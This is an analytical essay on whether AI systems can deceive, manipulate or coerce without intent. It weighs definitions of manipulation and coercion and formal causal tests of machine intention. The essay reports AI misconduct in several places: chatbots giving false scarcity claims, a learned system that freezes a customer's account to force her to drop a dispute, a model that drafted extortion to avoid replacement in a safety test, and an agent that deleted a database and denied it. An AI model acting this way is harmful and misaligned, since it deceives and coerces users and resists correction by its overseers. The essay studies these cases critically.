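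Manne's example applies only partly to machines. It suggests that a lack of conscious awareness is no defence, so a chatbot couldn't be excused on the grounds that it is unconscious. But Joan presumably has an aim that she hides from herself, and that aim explains the presents. To count as manipulative, a machine would still need some state that plays the same role.

The least demanding of these accounts is Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*. A manipulator M acts manipulatively towards a person S if and only if:

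- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons that S has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A machine can easily meet the second condition, because it requires that something be missing from the manipulator's mind. Only the first condition requires an aim. Under this definition, the designers of a meditation app are manipulating users if they would have chosen reminders as a way to keep people using the app, even if the reminders gave users no insight into why they should meditate.

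Klenk suspects that machines may be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most of them can't grasp causes, let alone what a reason is. This was a fair description of many recommender systems, but language models can now explain the reasons for and against a purchase. Klenk's definition of manipulation may still apply to them. Suppose a chatbot explains a product well, but would have used a fake countdown clock if training had shown that clocks sell more. Then the chatbot's explanation may reveal reasons, but that is not why the chatbot uses it.

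This definition is broad enough to cover much ordinary selling and many things that parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a neutral term, leaving it to a separate theory to say when it is wrong. A shop could then admit that its chatbot manipulates customers but argue that every good window display does the same.

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) separates manipulative conduct from manipulated behaviour. Behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be an android, Othello's jealousy would seem no less manipulated, whatever the android's capacities. If the jealousy had come from a bad dream, it would be tragic but not manipulated. This is a good reason to think that victims can have a complaint even when the machine has no intentions. But the dream and the android's lies could have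 the same effect on Othello, so the difference must lie in what makes the android's influence unjust. In the original play, Klenk locates the injustice in Iago's disregard for Othello's reasons, which is again a fact about the manipulator.

### Four axes, none of them simple

Carroll and colleagues describe incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI can vary, but they don't choose between the definitions.

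The first is the most technical. One way to find incentives is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows running from the system's decisions through the things they affect to the reward that the system is trained to increase. There is an incentive to control something if a path from a decision to the reward passes through it. For a system that chooses social media posts, one path might be

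post shown → user's mood → later clicks → reward

and the system would then have an incentive to influence the user's mood. Such an incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, and manipulation doesn't require one, since a system with random settings could, by an extraordinary fluke, produce manipulative output without having been trained at all. It is also often unclear how to draw the diagram, for instance where a person's beliefs stop and her preferences begin. A diagram of the reward alone would also miss manipulation that a model copied from its training data.

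Requiring intent is meant to exclude accidental cases. While learning, a system may try actions more or less at random, and one of them might be hidden, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think calling this manipulation is too lax unless the system does it consistently. But without an agreed way to measure intent, or agreement on how much is needed, developers can't easily reduce manipulation by targeting intent.

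Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They might be unaware that a system is operating at all, how it makes decisions or how its developer trained it, and it isn't obvious which of these matters. Researchers can't rely on asking people, who may misunderstand the system or say that it influenced them only because the question suggests it.

Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with their earlier selves is a poor method, because people change anyway, sometimes for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. Some researchers try to estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted without the recommender. The alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all, and choosing between them involves a value judgement. But a definition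 that leaves out harm is too broad. It would cover a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, which has to influence pupils to be useful.

Philosophers also disagree about where the harm lies. A process harm is the wrong in how someone was influenced, and an outcome harm is the damage the influence caused. Susser and colleagues consider the process harm fundamental, so on their view a program that secretly steers someone into eating well and exercising harms that person even as their health improves. Tarsney's standard would not count this as manipulation if the person would have endorsed the new habits when fully informed. Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, dispute the usual account of the process harm. They argue that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so whether a technology reduces autonomy has to be tested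 and does not follow from the definition of manipulation.

To illustrate these axes, suppose a video platform's recommender is trained to maximise viewing time. It learns to lead people into long series, because after six episodes they feel they have invested too much to stop. The system has a clear incentive to do this. The evidence for intent is stronger if it optimises over months, and can give up some clicks now to build a habit later, than if it only predicts the next click. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have considered long-term optimisation partly to reduce clickbait, and that it could make manipulation harder to detect. Even a system that looks only one step ahead may be shaped by long-term pressure, because engineers keep retraining and adjusting it in ways that raise profits.

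The influence is partly covert, since users know that something is choosing their videos but few know why it chose this series. To assess harm, the platform could ask people in advance how much time they want to spend watching, and ask afterwards whether they are glad of the change. However, the platform has an obvious interest in not learning the answers, and outside researchers rarely have access to the system.

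This recommender therefore clearly satisfies one axis and satisfies the others to an unknown degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to describe such systems, including that they manipulate only in a looser sense or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) makes a more definite proposal, replacing the requirement of intention with a requirement that the influence not be accidental. The recommender keeps people watching because of what it optimises for, so its influence is not accidental even if nobody intended it. This function-based criterion separates the recommender from a fluke but not from the maths program, whose influence is not accidental either, so it still needs an account of which influences are bad.

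Guilt-tripping raises a different problem because it can be done openly. In Barnhill's example, which Klenk uses, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike has an incentive and an intention, and Janice loses her holiday, but he hides nothing from her.

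Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They reason that people who know about an influence and accept it are being persuaded, while people who know about it and don't accept it are being coerced. Janice fits neither description well. She has been given little reason to think New York is dangerous, but she is still free to go.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator tried to hide the tactic and failed. This may be true of a salesman who appeals to a customer's pride and gets caught, but Mike isn't trying to hide anything. Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a tactic stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it, so whether it counts depends on the victim rather than the manipulator. This objection is weaker than Janice's case, because deception also depends on whether the victim is fooled.

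Noggle's 1996 definition also has trouble with Mike, because Mike thinks Janice ought to feel guilty. Of the definitions above, Baron's and Barnhill's fit his case best. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations on the European Union's rules against manipulative AI, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) treat covertness as a good proxy for regulators to use, though one that will sometimes fail. This seems right, because a test for hidden influence would miss a companion chatbot that openly pressures a user by telling her how lonely it will be if she logs off.

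### Threats, offers and the baseline

Coercion is usually open, because a threat that nobody notices can't make anyone comply. The philosopher Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) gave the conditions that most later writers start from. In simplified form, one person coerces another into not doing something if:

- The coercer threatens to bring about a consequence if the victim does it, and knows that this is a threat.
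- The consequence makes doing it substantially less attractive to the victim.
- The coercer makes the threat in order to stop the victim, and intends the victim to recognise it.
- The victim knows of the threat and does not do the thing.
- Part of the victim's reason is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.

The robber's case fits if the act the victim forgoes is keeping the wallet. The first condition requires the coercer to know something, and the third requires an intention. The others concern the victim's options, knowledge, reasons and conduct. When language models write blackmail messages in safety tests, the penalty and the demand are usually clear, so the dispute is mainly about whether the model has the required knowledge and intention.

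The condition about intention helps separate threats from warnings. Nozick discussed an employer who tells workers that the business will close if they vote for a union. If he expects he couldn't afford to stay open, he is warning them. If he would close it only to deter them, he is threatening them. The workers could hear the same words and face the same choice in both cases.

We also have to distinguish threats from offers, which propose to make people better off if they accept. Whether a proposal does this depends on the baseline we compare it with. Nozick used the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. These two baselines can conflict. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict,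 but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick judged it a threat, and suggested that when the baselines conflict we should use the one the victim would prefer.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal coerces someone if it leaves her no reasonable alternative to complying and if it is wrong to make it. Whether it is wrong usually depends on a moral baseline, that is, on whether refusing would leave her worse off than she has a right to be. For example, a prosecutor may tell a defendant to plead guilty to a lesser charge or face trial on a graver one. Even if the defendant has no attractive option, Wertheimer argued that this is not coercion if the prosecutor is entitled to bring the graver charge. Neither condition includes the proposer's intent, although it may be hard to call something a proposal if nobody is making it.

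If we use a moral baseline, we have to know whether a proposal is wrong before we can call it coercive, so we can't then say that it is wrong because it is coercive. David Zimmerman tried to avoid this problem in 1981 by asking whether the proposer is actively keeping the victim out of a situation that she would much prefer. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island with no other work, and offers him a job at starvation wages. By this test the offer is coercive, but the same offer from a second factory owner who had nothing to do with the kidnapping is not, although the man's options are just as bad.

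According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Wood also prefers definitions that identify facts and leave the moral judgement for later. Carroll and colleagues adopt his definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice. They suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power over users who depend on it by hiding results to serve its own objectives. This goes well beyond the ordinary meaning of coercion, since the users have received no demand and may not know that they have lost an option.

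### The frozen account

Suppose a payment company trains an automated system to close customer disputes quickly. Ines disputes a £60 fee. The system freezes her account, which contains her rent money, and sends her a message saying she can use the account again once she drops the dispute. Her rent is due tomorrow, so she drops the dispute. Nobody at the company chose this tactic or knows about it. Training made the tactic more common because the tactic closed disputes.

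Two variations change very little for Ines. In the first, the system freezes the account because of suspicious payments and asks her to upload her passport, as the company is entitled to do. In the second, a software fault locks the account. By coincidence, withdrawing a dispute clears the fault, and Ines learns this from another customer.

| Account of coercion | Learned demand | Passport check | Software fault |
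|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Only if the system or company knows of the threat and intends it to work | Probably not, if customers can expect such checks | No |
| Wertheimer | Yes, if the message counts as a proposal | No | No |
| Zimmerman | Yes, if the message counts as a proposal | Possibly, since the company is keeping her from her money | No |
| No acceptable alternative | Yes | Yes, if she must have the money | Yes |
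| Function-based | Yes | Not if the checks persist because they catch fraud | No |

The baseline matters even in the first case. Ines's account is already frozen when she reads the message, so the company seems to be offering an improvement, but she is worse off than she was the day before. If the company froze every disputed account, customers would come to expect it, and a baseline defined only by what is expected would classify the threat as an offer because the company makes it so often. A moral baseline avoids this result because the money belongs to Ines.

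On Wertheimer's account, we can treat the message as the company's proposal, much as we would a form letter that no employee has read. Nozick's conditions are harder to meet. The company does not know that it is threatening anyone, and whether the system knows or intends anything is the question we started with. If Ines complains and the managers keep the system running because it saves money, the company then has the knowledge and intention that Nozick requires.

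An effect-based definition works worst for coercion. A deceived person has a false belief, and researchers can look for discrimination by comparing groups. Ines has no false beliefs and reasons well. She loses her good options and gives in, which often happens to people because of poverty, bad luck or lawful authority. Tarsney's test for manipulation can't identify the coercion either, because even a fully informed Ines would withdraw the dispute, since her rent matters more than £60.

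Successful threats can also leave little evidence. If the message had arrived before the freeze, Ines would have given in, the account would have stayed open, and the company's records would show a customer who changed her mind. To find the threat, an investigator would have to know what the system would have done if she had refused.

The function-based definition does better, and it does not require an intention. An investigator could check whether freezes follow disputes, whether they end when customers give in, and whether the system would stop using them if customers stopped giving in. These checks would distinguish the learned demand from the software fault. They would be less decisive about the passport check, which also ends when the customer complies and may persist partly because customers comply. We can't explain why the passport check is acceptable and the learned demand is not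 without knowing what the company is entitled to ask of Ines, and we can't learn that by measuring the effects on her.

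## Formal tests for whether a machine intends an outcome

The traditional definition of deception, Nozick's conditions for coercion and most definitions of manipulation require an aim or an intention, but they don't provide a way to identify one in a machine. Some computer scientists define intention by what an agent would do if circumstances changed. In an example from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so making them grow is her reason for watering them. We can work this out from her choices without knowing anything about her experience, so we can reason the same way about a program that may have none.

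The same method separates aims from side effects. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

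### Incentives and intentions

To apply this to a machine, researchers use the same causal influence diagrams that help them find incentives to manipulate people. A square stands for the agent's decision, a circle for a fact or outcome, and a diamond for utility, the quantity that the agent tries to increase. For the shop chatbot, the diagram might be

message → customer's belief about the stock → sale → utility

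*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines incentives more precisely. Roughly, there is an incentive to control the customer's belief if every optimal way of choosing messages affects utility through that belief. A causal path from the message to utility through the belief makes such an incentive possible, but whether it exists depends on the probabilities and utilities involved.

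An incentive of this kind is a property of the task, and a system that faces it may not act on it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes on such a path, but it need not intend all of them.

Developers can remove an incentive without knowing what their system intends. Everitt and colleagues describe a recommender that gets more clicks by changing its users' opinions. If its developer instead rewards it for the clicks a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions, changing those opinions no longer increases its reward. Similarly, if the shop could predict the sales its chatbot would make to customers who knew the true stock, it could reward the chatbot for those sales.

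### Holding an outcome fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, consider an agent that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might work and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. They define three things it can intend:

- It intends an action if it had an alternative and expected no alternative to do better.
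- It intends to affect a variable if some alternative would be at least as good once that variable had the value that the chosen action gives it.
- It intends a particular value of that variable if it thinks the value possible and expects no other possible value to be better.

People often act for several reasons at once. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, even if none of these benefits alone would be enough to make her give. Both definitions therefore let us hold a set of outcomes fixed, but the set must be as small as possible. Otherwise it could include the charity's newsletter, which she receives but doesn't want.

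Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires an intended value to be the best one, which can give implausible results. Suppose a video recommender earns utility whenever a video is playing, and some users fall asleep with the app on. This is the best possible result for the recommender, though it can't make anyone fall asleep. Ward and colleagues point out that, under this definition, the recommender counts as intending people to watch if they fall asleep, but not if it has lured them with addictive videos.

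Ward and colleagues drop this requirement and hold fixed particular outcomes in particular circumstances. Let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π′ be an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y as π would make it)

where EU is expected utility, and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would satisfy the condition. It follows that an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't influence.

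### Two chatbots with the same false line

Suppose the shop's shelves are full. If the chatbot says "only two left", the customer buys with probability 0.30. If it tells the truth, she buys with probability 0.20. The whole difference comes from her belief that stock is low. The chatbot gets a utility of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise.

A second bot sends the same message only because it is common in the sales conversations the bot learned from. Its utility measures how typical a reply is of those conversations. Suppose the false message scores 0.90 and the true one scores 0.40.

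| Expected utility | "Only two left" | Truth | Truth, if the customer believed in the shortage anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales bot | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Copying bot | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two bots mislead customers equally often and sell equally well, but only the sales bot intends the customer's false belief. Telling the truth is normally worse for the sales bot than telling the falsehood, but it becomes just as good if the customer is guaranteed to hold the false belief anyway. The sales bot therefore sends the message to create that belief, which it intends as a means to a sale. Guaranteeing the belief makes no difference to the copying bot, so that bot does not intend it.

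The requirement to use as few circumstances as possible has an odd result. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 20 would buy whatever the bot said, 10 would buy only if they thought stock was low, and 70 would never buy. If those 10 were guaranteed to hold the false belief, the bot would sell with probability 0.30 even if it told the truth. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the bot therefore intends to mislead only those 10, although it sends everyone the same message and may be unable to tell which customers they are. We would normally say that a swindler who sends the same letter to 100 people intends to mislead all of them.

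Researchers have found a similar difference between real systems. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to collect a coin, which by default is at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on these levels seemed to pursue the coin, but it still ran to the end when researchers placed the coin directly in front of it. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its route when the coin moved. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

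### Foreseen side effects

Bob's indifference to Alice's car is a poor excuse, and criminal law often rejects such excuses. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) tests Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition on the case of a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He gets 100 units of utility from the payment, would have got 1 from going shopping instead, and loses some utility if the passengers die. The definition implies that he intended the explosion and the payment but not the deaths, even if he was certain that everyone on board would die.

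Ashton therefore defines several kinds of intent, modelled on criminal law, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021):

- **Direct intent** requires that the agent could have acted otherwise, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who attempts a very long shot still intends to kill.
- **Means-end intent** covers the steps needed to reach a directly intended result. In an English case, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption still intended to corrupt an official.
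- **Oblique intent** covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain, either given its action or given that its plan succeeds.
- **Ulterior intent** covers what the agent is already committed to doing later if certain circumstances arise.

The second way of having oblique intent matters when a plan will probably fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive. But they will almost certainly die if the plan works, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths.

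This could change the verdict on the copying bot. The bot obliquely intends the false belief if it intends to produce a typical reply and predicts that almost every customer will believe the false line, but not if it makes no predictions about customers. An investigator would have to find out what the bot predicts, but not how much utility it assigns to each outcome.

Ashton's definitions, by contrast, are too broad. Planting the bomb also prevents the owner from going shopping, and the definitions count this as obliquely intended, which Ashton admits is slightly strange. More seriously, the definition of direct intent lets us infer that an agent aimed at a result whenever it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this as what courts do when they can't observe a person's mental state directly. But read literally, the definition makes the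 passengers' deaths directly intended too, because leaving the bomb at home would have made those deaths less likely. This removes the distinction between direct and oblique intent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention, which gives them another way to respond to side effects. An agent's degree of blame for an outcome is how much more probable its action made the outcome than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was costly. If every customer believes "only two left" and none would have believed in a shortage after hearing the truth, both bots have a degree of 1 for the false belief, before any reduction for cost. For the purchase, the degree is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. They also allow blame to be calculated from the probabilities an agent should have had, so a doctor who never read a drug's warnings can't escape blame through ignorance.

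### A formal definition of deception

Using a related account of intention, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, propose that an agent S deceives a target T about a claim if:

- S intends to bring about T's decision.
- T believes the claim, and it is false.
- S does not believe the claim.

They also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had known the claim was false.

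In their main example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and its enemy attacks only if it retreats. The army gets 2 units of utility for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its strength. Retreating suits a weak army but earns it only 1, because the enemy then attacks, while defending earns it 2. A weak army therefore defends, and the enemy stays away. The enemy acts as it would if it knew the army was strong, and it would have attacked if it had known the army was weak, so it falsely believes the army is strong.

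The army meets the third condition because its behaviour does not depend on its strength, not because it can see that it is weak. It defends whether it is weak or strong, so it does not count as believing that it is strong. The same applies to a sales bot that says "only two left" whatever the stock. If the bot instead follows an out-of-date stock list, and would have said something else if the list had been different, it acts as though stock really is low, and its false claim is a mistake.

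Defining belief by behaviour also limits who can be deceived. Of the 100 customers, only the 10 who buy because of the supposed shortage count as believing in it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) explains that we could not identify the belief from the others' behaviour. A customer who told her friends about the shortage would have acted on the belief, but the diagram of the shop doesn't include such actions.

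The definition can also count some accidents as deception, because it requires S to intend T's decision but not the false belief behind it. Suppose a chatbot offers a genuine discount to get a sale, and a customer buys because she wrongly concludes that the product is about to be discontinued. The chatbot intends the purchase and does not believe the product is being discontinued, so it meets all three conditions. Requiring S to intend the false belief as well would exclude this case.

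### Choosing the model and the alternatives

These tests require the agent's utility, a causal model and a set of alternatives, and a mistake about any of them can reverse the result. If we assumed that the copying bot had a utility of 1 for each sale, we would conclude that it intended to mislead people.

The result depends just as much on which variables the causal model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop where hitting one man will stop it. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a variable for his death but no separate one for hitting him, the definition implies that the person intends to kill him. Halpern and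 Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the second model suits someone who can't imagine the man surviving.

An agent's own causal model may also be wrong or incomplete. In one example, Louis plans to kill his uncle, but on the way to his uncle's house he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not intend that death, because in his own model the pedestrian is a stranger. This creates a loophole for machines. Ashton notes that an algorithm might avoid intending a crime by misjudging how likely its actions are to cause it, and that some learning systems never explicitly predict results.

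Suppose the sales bot could also have said "the sale ends tonight", which is also false and also leads to a sale with probability 0.30. If we include that message among the alternatives, one alternative is already as good as "only two left" before we hold anything fixed. Taken literally, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition then implies that the bot did not intend the belief about stock. They let the investigator choose which alternatives to compare, and suggest including the default action or the morally right one. Comparing the false line only with the truth gives the sensible answer that the bot did intend the belief, but then a moral judgement helps to decide what the bot intended.

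### When nobody knows the utility

A language model has no explicit list of its values, and the reward used in training may differ from what the model learned to pursue. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, in which an investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. A change is evidence that the system intended the outcome.

This test provably agrees with the original definition if the system always adapts optimally and keeps its original policy only when that policy is strictly better. The sales bot shows why the second condition is needed. If the customer will believe in the shortage whatever the bot says, the truth and the false line both sell at 0.30, so the bot might keep sending the false line by default. If complaints also reduced its payoff by 0.01 for each false line, it would have a reason to switch to the truth.

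The test is also very permissive. A thermostat would pass, because it stops heating a room that the sun has already warmed. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that we can better describe as maximising utility.

They demonstrated the test on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin, which suggests that it intended the user to get help. In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple.

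In a third demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have led the model to give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive.

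Later work suggests this problem is general. *Compared to What?* (2026) explains that editing one fact in a prompt also changes its wording and grammar, so the effect of the fact alone is not well defined. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A changed answer may therefore come from the model taking on a different role rather than from its original aim.

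The assumption that models pursue goals optimally is also doubtful. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI used their abilities towards a given goal, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent while changing its environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also examined the agent's internal activity for information about its goal, because an agent that fails may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

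An investigator could still learn something about the shop's chatbot by comparing many conversations in which the customer says she already thinks stock is low with others in which she says something irrelevant of similar length. If the chatbot says "only two left" less often in the first group, that suggests it uses the line to create that belief. But an honest assistant would also avoid repeating what a customer already knows, so the investigator would have to vary the real stock as well and check whether the chatbot uses the line when the shelves are full. Even then, Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, would count a preference for the false line as deceit only if the advantage of misleading the customer contributed to that preference.

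## The argument that a system without a motive cannot do the harm

Testing a chatbot for intentions is slow, and the result can depend on which alternatives the investigator compares. The no-motive argument would make the tests unnecessary. In full, it has four steps:

1. An act counts as deception, manipulation, discrimination or coercion only if whoever does it has a certain motive.
2. An AI system has no such motive.
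3. So an AI system can't deceive, manipulate, discriminate against or coerce anyone.
4. So there is nothing to test for or regulate.

Few people defend all four steps. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos came close in a 2020 Spectator article, *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*. He called algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias", compared them to the formula for a straight line, and wrote that they "can't be racist or sexist". He accepted that data and data scientists can be biased, but concluded that "debiasing" an algorithm means adding bias to it.

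Others conclude only that the word "lie" doesn't apply. James Hendler, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, defines lying as intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it. "An AI system has no intentions," he says in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, so by this definition it can't lie. He presents this as a point about the definition, and attributes what a model conceals to its developers' decisions. A philosopher writing for The Conversation in 2023 thought ChatGPT "can give false statements, but not lie", because it can't take responsibility for what it says.

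Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that today's language models have no desires of their own, and concludes from this that there is "no reason to fear" that they will develop a will to live and trick us to avoid shutdown, unless we tell them to.

Companies can also use parts of this argument. Four job applicants are suing Workday, which sells hiring software, for discrimination. Workday says in *Trust by Design* that its recruiting tools are not designed to identify traits such as race or age, and that the court has dismissed all claims of intentional discrimination. It also says there is no evidence that its technology harms protected groups. That last claim is about effects, and if true it would be a much better defence, because the court let the case continue on a theory that doesn't require intent, as Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener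 Faces Bias Lawsuit* explains.

### A motive is not an intention

The first premise is false if it really means motive, since kind liars such as Jacobo deceive people too. Replacing "motive" with "intention" gives a premise that many philosophers accept, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. People who say that a chatbot has no motive often mean that it feels no greed, malice or desire, which doesn't show that it has no aims. A chess program feels no hostility towards the opposing king, but it may sacrifice its queen because that leads to checkmate.

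A system without intentions may be unable to lie, but it can still cause the harm a lie would cause. Communications of the ACM reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database and then denied it. If the agent had no intentions, it didn't lie, but the database was still gone, and anyone who believed the denial would have looked for the cause in the wrong place. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the software developer Simon Willison prefers to warn the public now and discuss the linguistics later. The warning is just as necessary if "lie" is replaced with "false statement".

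### Looking for the motive in the wrong place

Domingos supports the second premise by pointing out that formulas know nothing about race or gender. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, replies that if x is biased, then ax + b will be biased too. Suppose a company scores job applicants with the formula

y = 2x + 10

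where x is a rating from an interviewer, and interviewers rate women 5 points too low. Women's scores will then be 10 points too low, because the formula doubles the error. The interviewers may have a prejudice even though the formula has none. Gelman adds that we could correct the scores by first subtracting the bias from x, but that we usually don't know how large it is.

*The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) raises a more general objection. Many AI researchers believe that the mind is an algorithm, and Domingos himself has suggested that the brain runs a single "master algorithm" for learning. If people are algorithms, and algorithms can't be biased, then people can't be biased either, which is absurd. Someone who denies that people are algorithms can escape this objection, but still has to explain what makes people capable of bias, and it isn't enough to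 observe that a computer runs on mathematics.

Bridewell and colleagues trace the confusion to the word "bias". Every learning program has an inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to generalise from examples, such as that the data lie on a straight line. Its training sample may also leave out some groups, and accurate data may record an unfair society. They suggest the more plausible premise that a general learning algorithm has no social bias before it is trained on any data. That may be true, but employers screen applicants with algorithms that have already been trained.

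The defender may also be overlooking the intent of the people who use or build the system. Someone who uses a chatbot to write phishing emails intends to deceive, whether or not the chatbot does. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a system's developers may intend it to manipulate people. Starace and colleagues assess intent at the level of design and count an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. By this test, whoever built the shop's chatbot intended more sales but not the false claims about stock.

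Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, considers the objection that AI lacks the incentive and intention needed for manipulation, and looks for them in the designer, the product and the user. The app store description of Replika, a companion chatbot, promises an "actual emotional connection". Krook infers that its designers directly intend users to befriend it, and might indirectly intend to hold their attention for long periods. For harms the designers intended neither directly nor indirectly, he asks whether they could reasonably have foreseen them. Foreseeability is a sensible basis for holding a company responsible, but it is not a kind of intention. If we call it one, we adopt a less demanding definition without saying so.

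The system itself may also have intentions. In one safety test, researchers told GPT-4.5 that it was about to be replaced. It wrote in its private reasoning that the best move was to "leverage Kyle's sensitive personal situation", and then drafted an extortion email. A LawAI commentary argues that if a human extortionist had written this reasoning, any legal factfinder would "call it intent, not error".

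The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tells Quanta Magazine that a system could care about its survival only if it had something like a body, made of interdependent parts, that it had to maintain. A language model doesn't fall apart if it says the wrong thing, which is a serious reason to doubt that such a model wants to survive. But coercion doesn't require the coercer to care. A hired extortionist can be indifferent to his employer's plans and still intend the victim to pay. *AI Deception* appeals to functionalism, the view that a system has beliefs and goals if it has the right functional capabilities, whatever it is made of. On that view, a model might have the relevant intention without a body or feelings.

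### If nobody intends the harm

In some cases, the second premise may be true of everyone involved. The copying bot doesn't intend customers to believe its false line, and its developer and the shop may not know about the line. If they don't, and deception requires intention, nobody has deceived the customers.

We can still test and regulate a system that has no motive, just as we test brakes and medicines. The philosopher in The Conversation draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the claim that ChatGPT can't lie: we shouldn't trust it, because it can't vouch for what it tells us. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she doubts AI systems have a drive to preserve themselves, but she warned that if they have access to your bank account, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". The essay's exception for systems that we tell to trick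 us is also large, since anyone can give a model instructions.

The second premise also needs testing, because we can distinguish the sales bot from the copying bot only by investigating how each one chooses its messages.

Domingos also argues against debiasing without relying on motives, saying that a credit-scoring algorithm may have to reject more qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of women and men. Gelman agrees that attempts to remove bias can make things worse. This is a good reason to compare the drawbacks of different corrections, but doing so requires measuring how the algorithm treats each group, which the no-motive argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

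### Reasons to keep intention in the definition

We could accept all this and still want "deception" and the other terms to require intention. One reason is to exclude accidents, such as Steffi's mistake about the philosophy talk. Supporters of effect-based definitions can exclude such cases by requiring a pattern. Park and colleagues argue that it would be hard to dismiss all their examples as coincidence. But requiring a pattern doesn't exclude a chatbot that gives every bus passenger the wrong time because it has an old timetable. A supporter can reply that the passengers need the right time whatever caused the error, but most of us would still hesitate to call the error deception.

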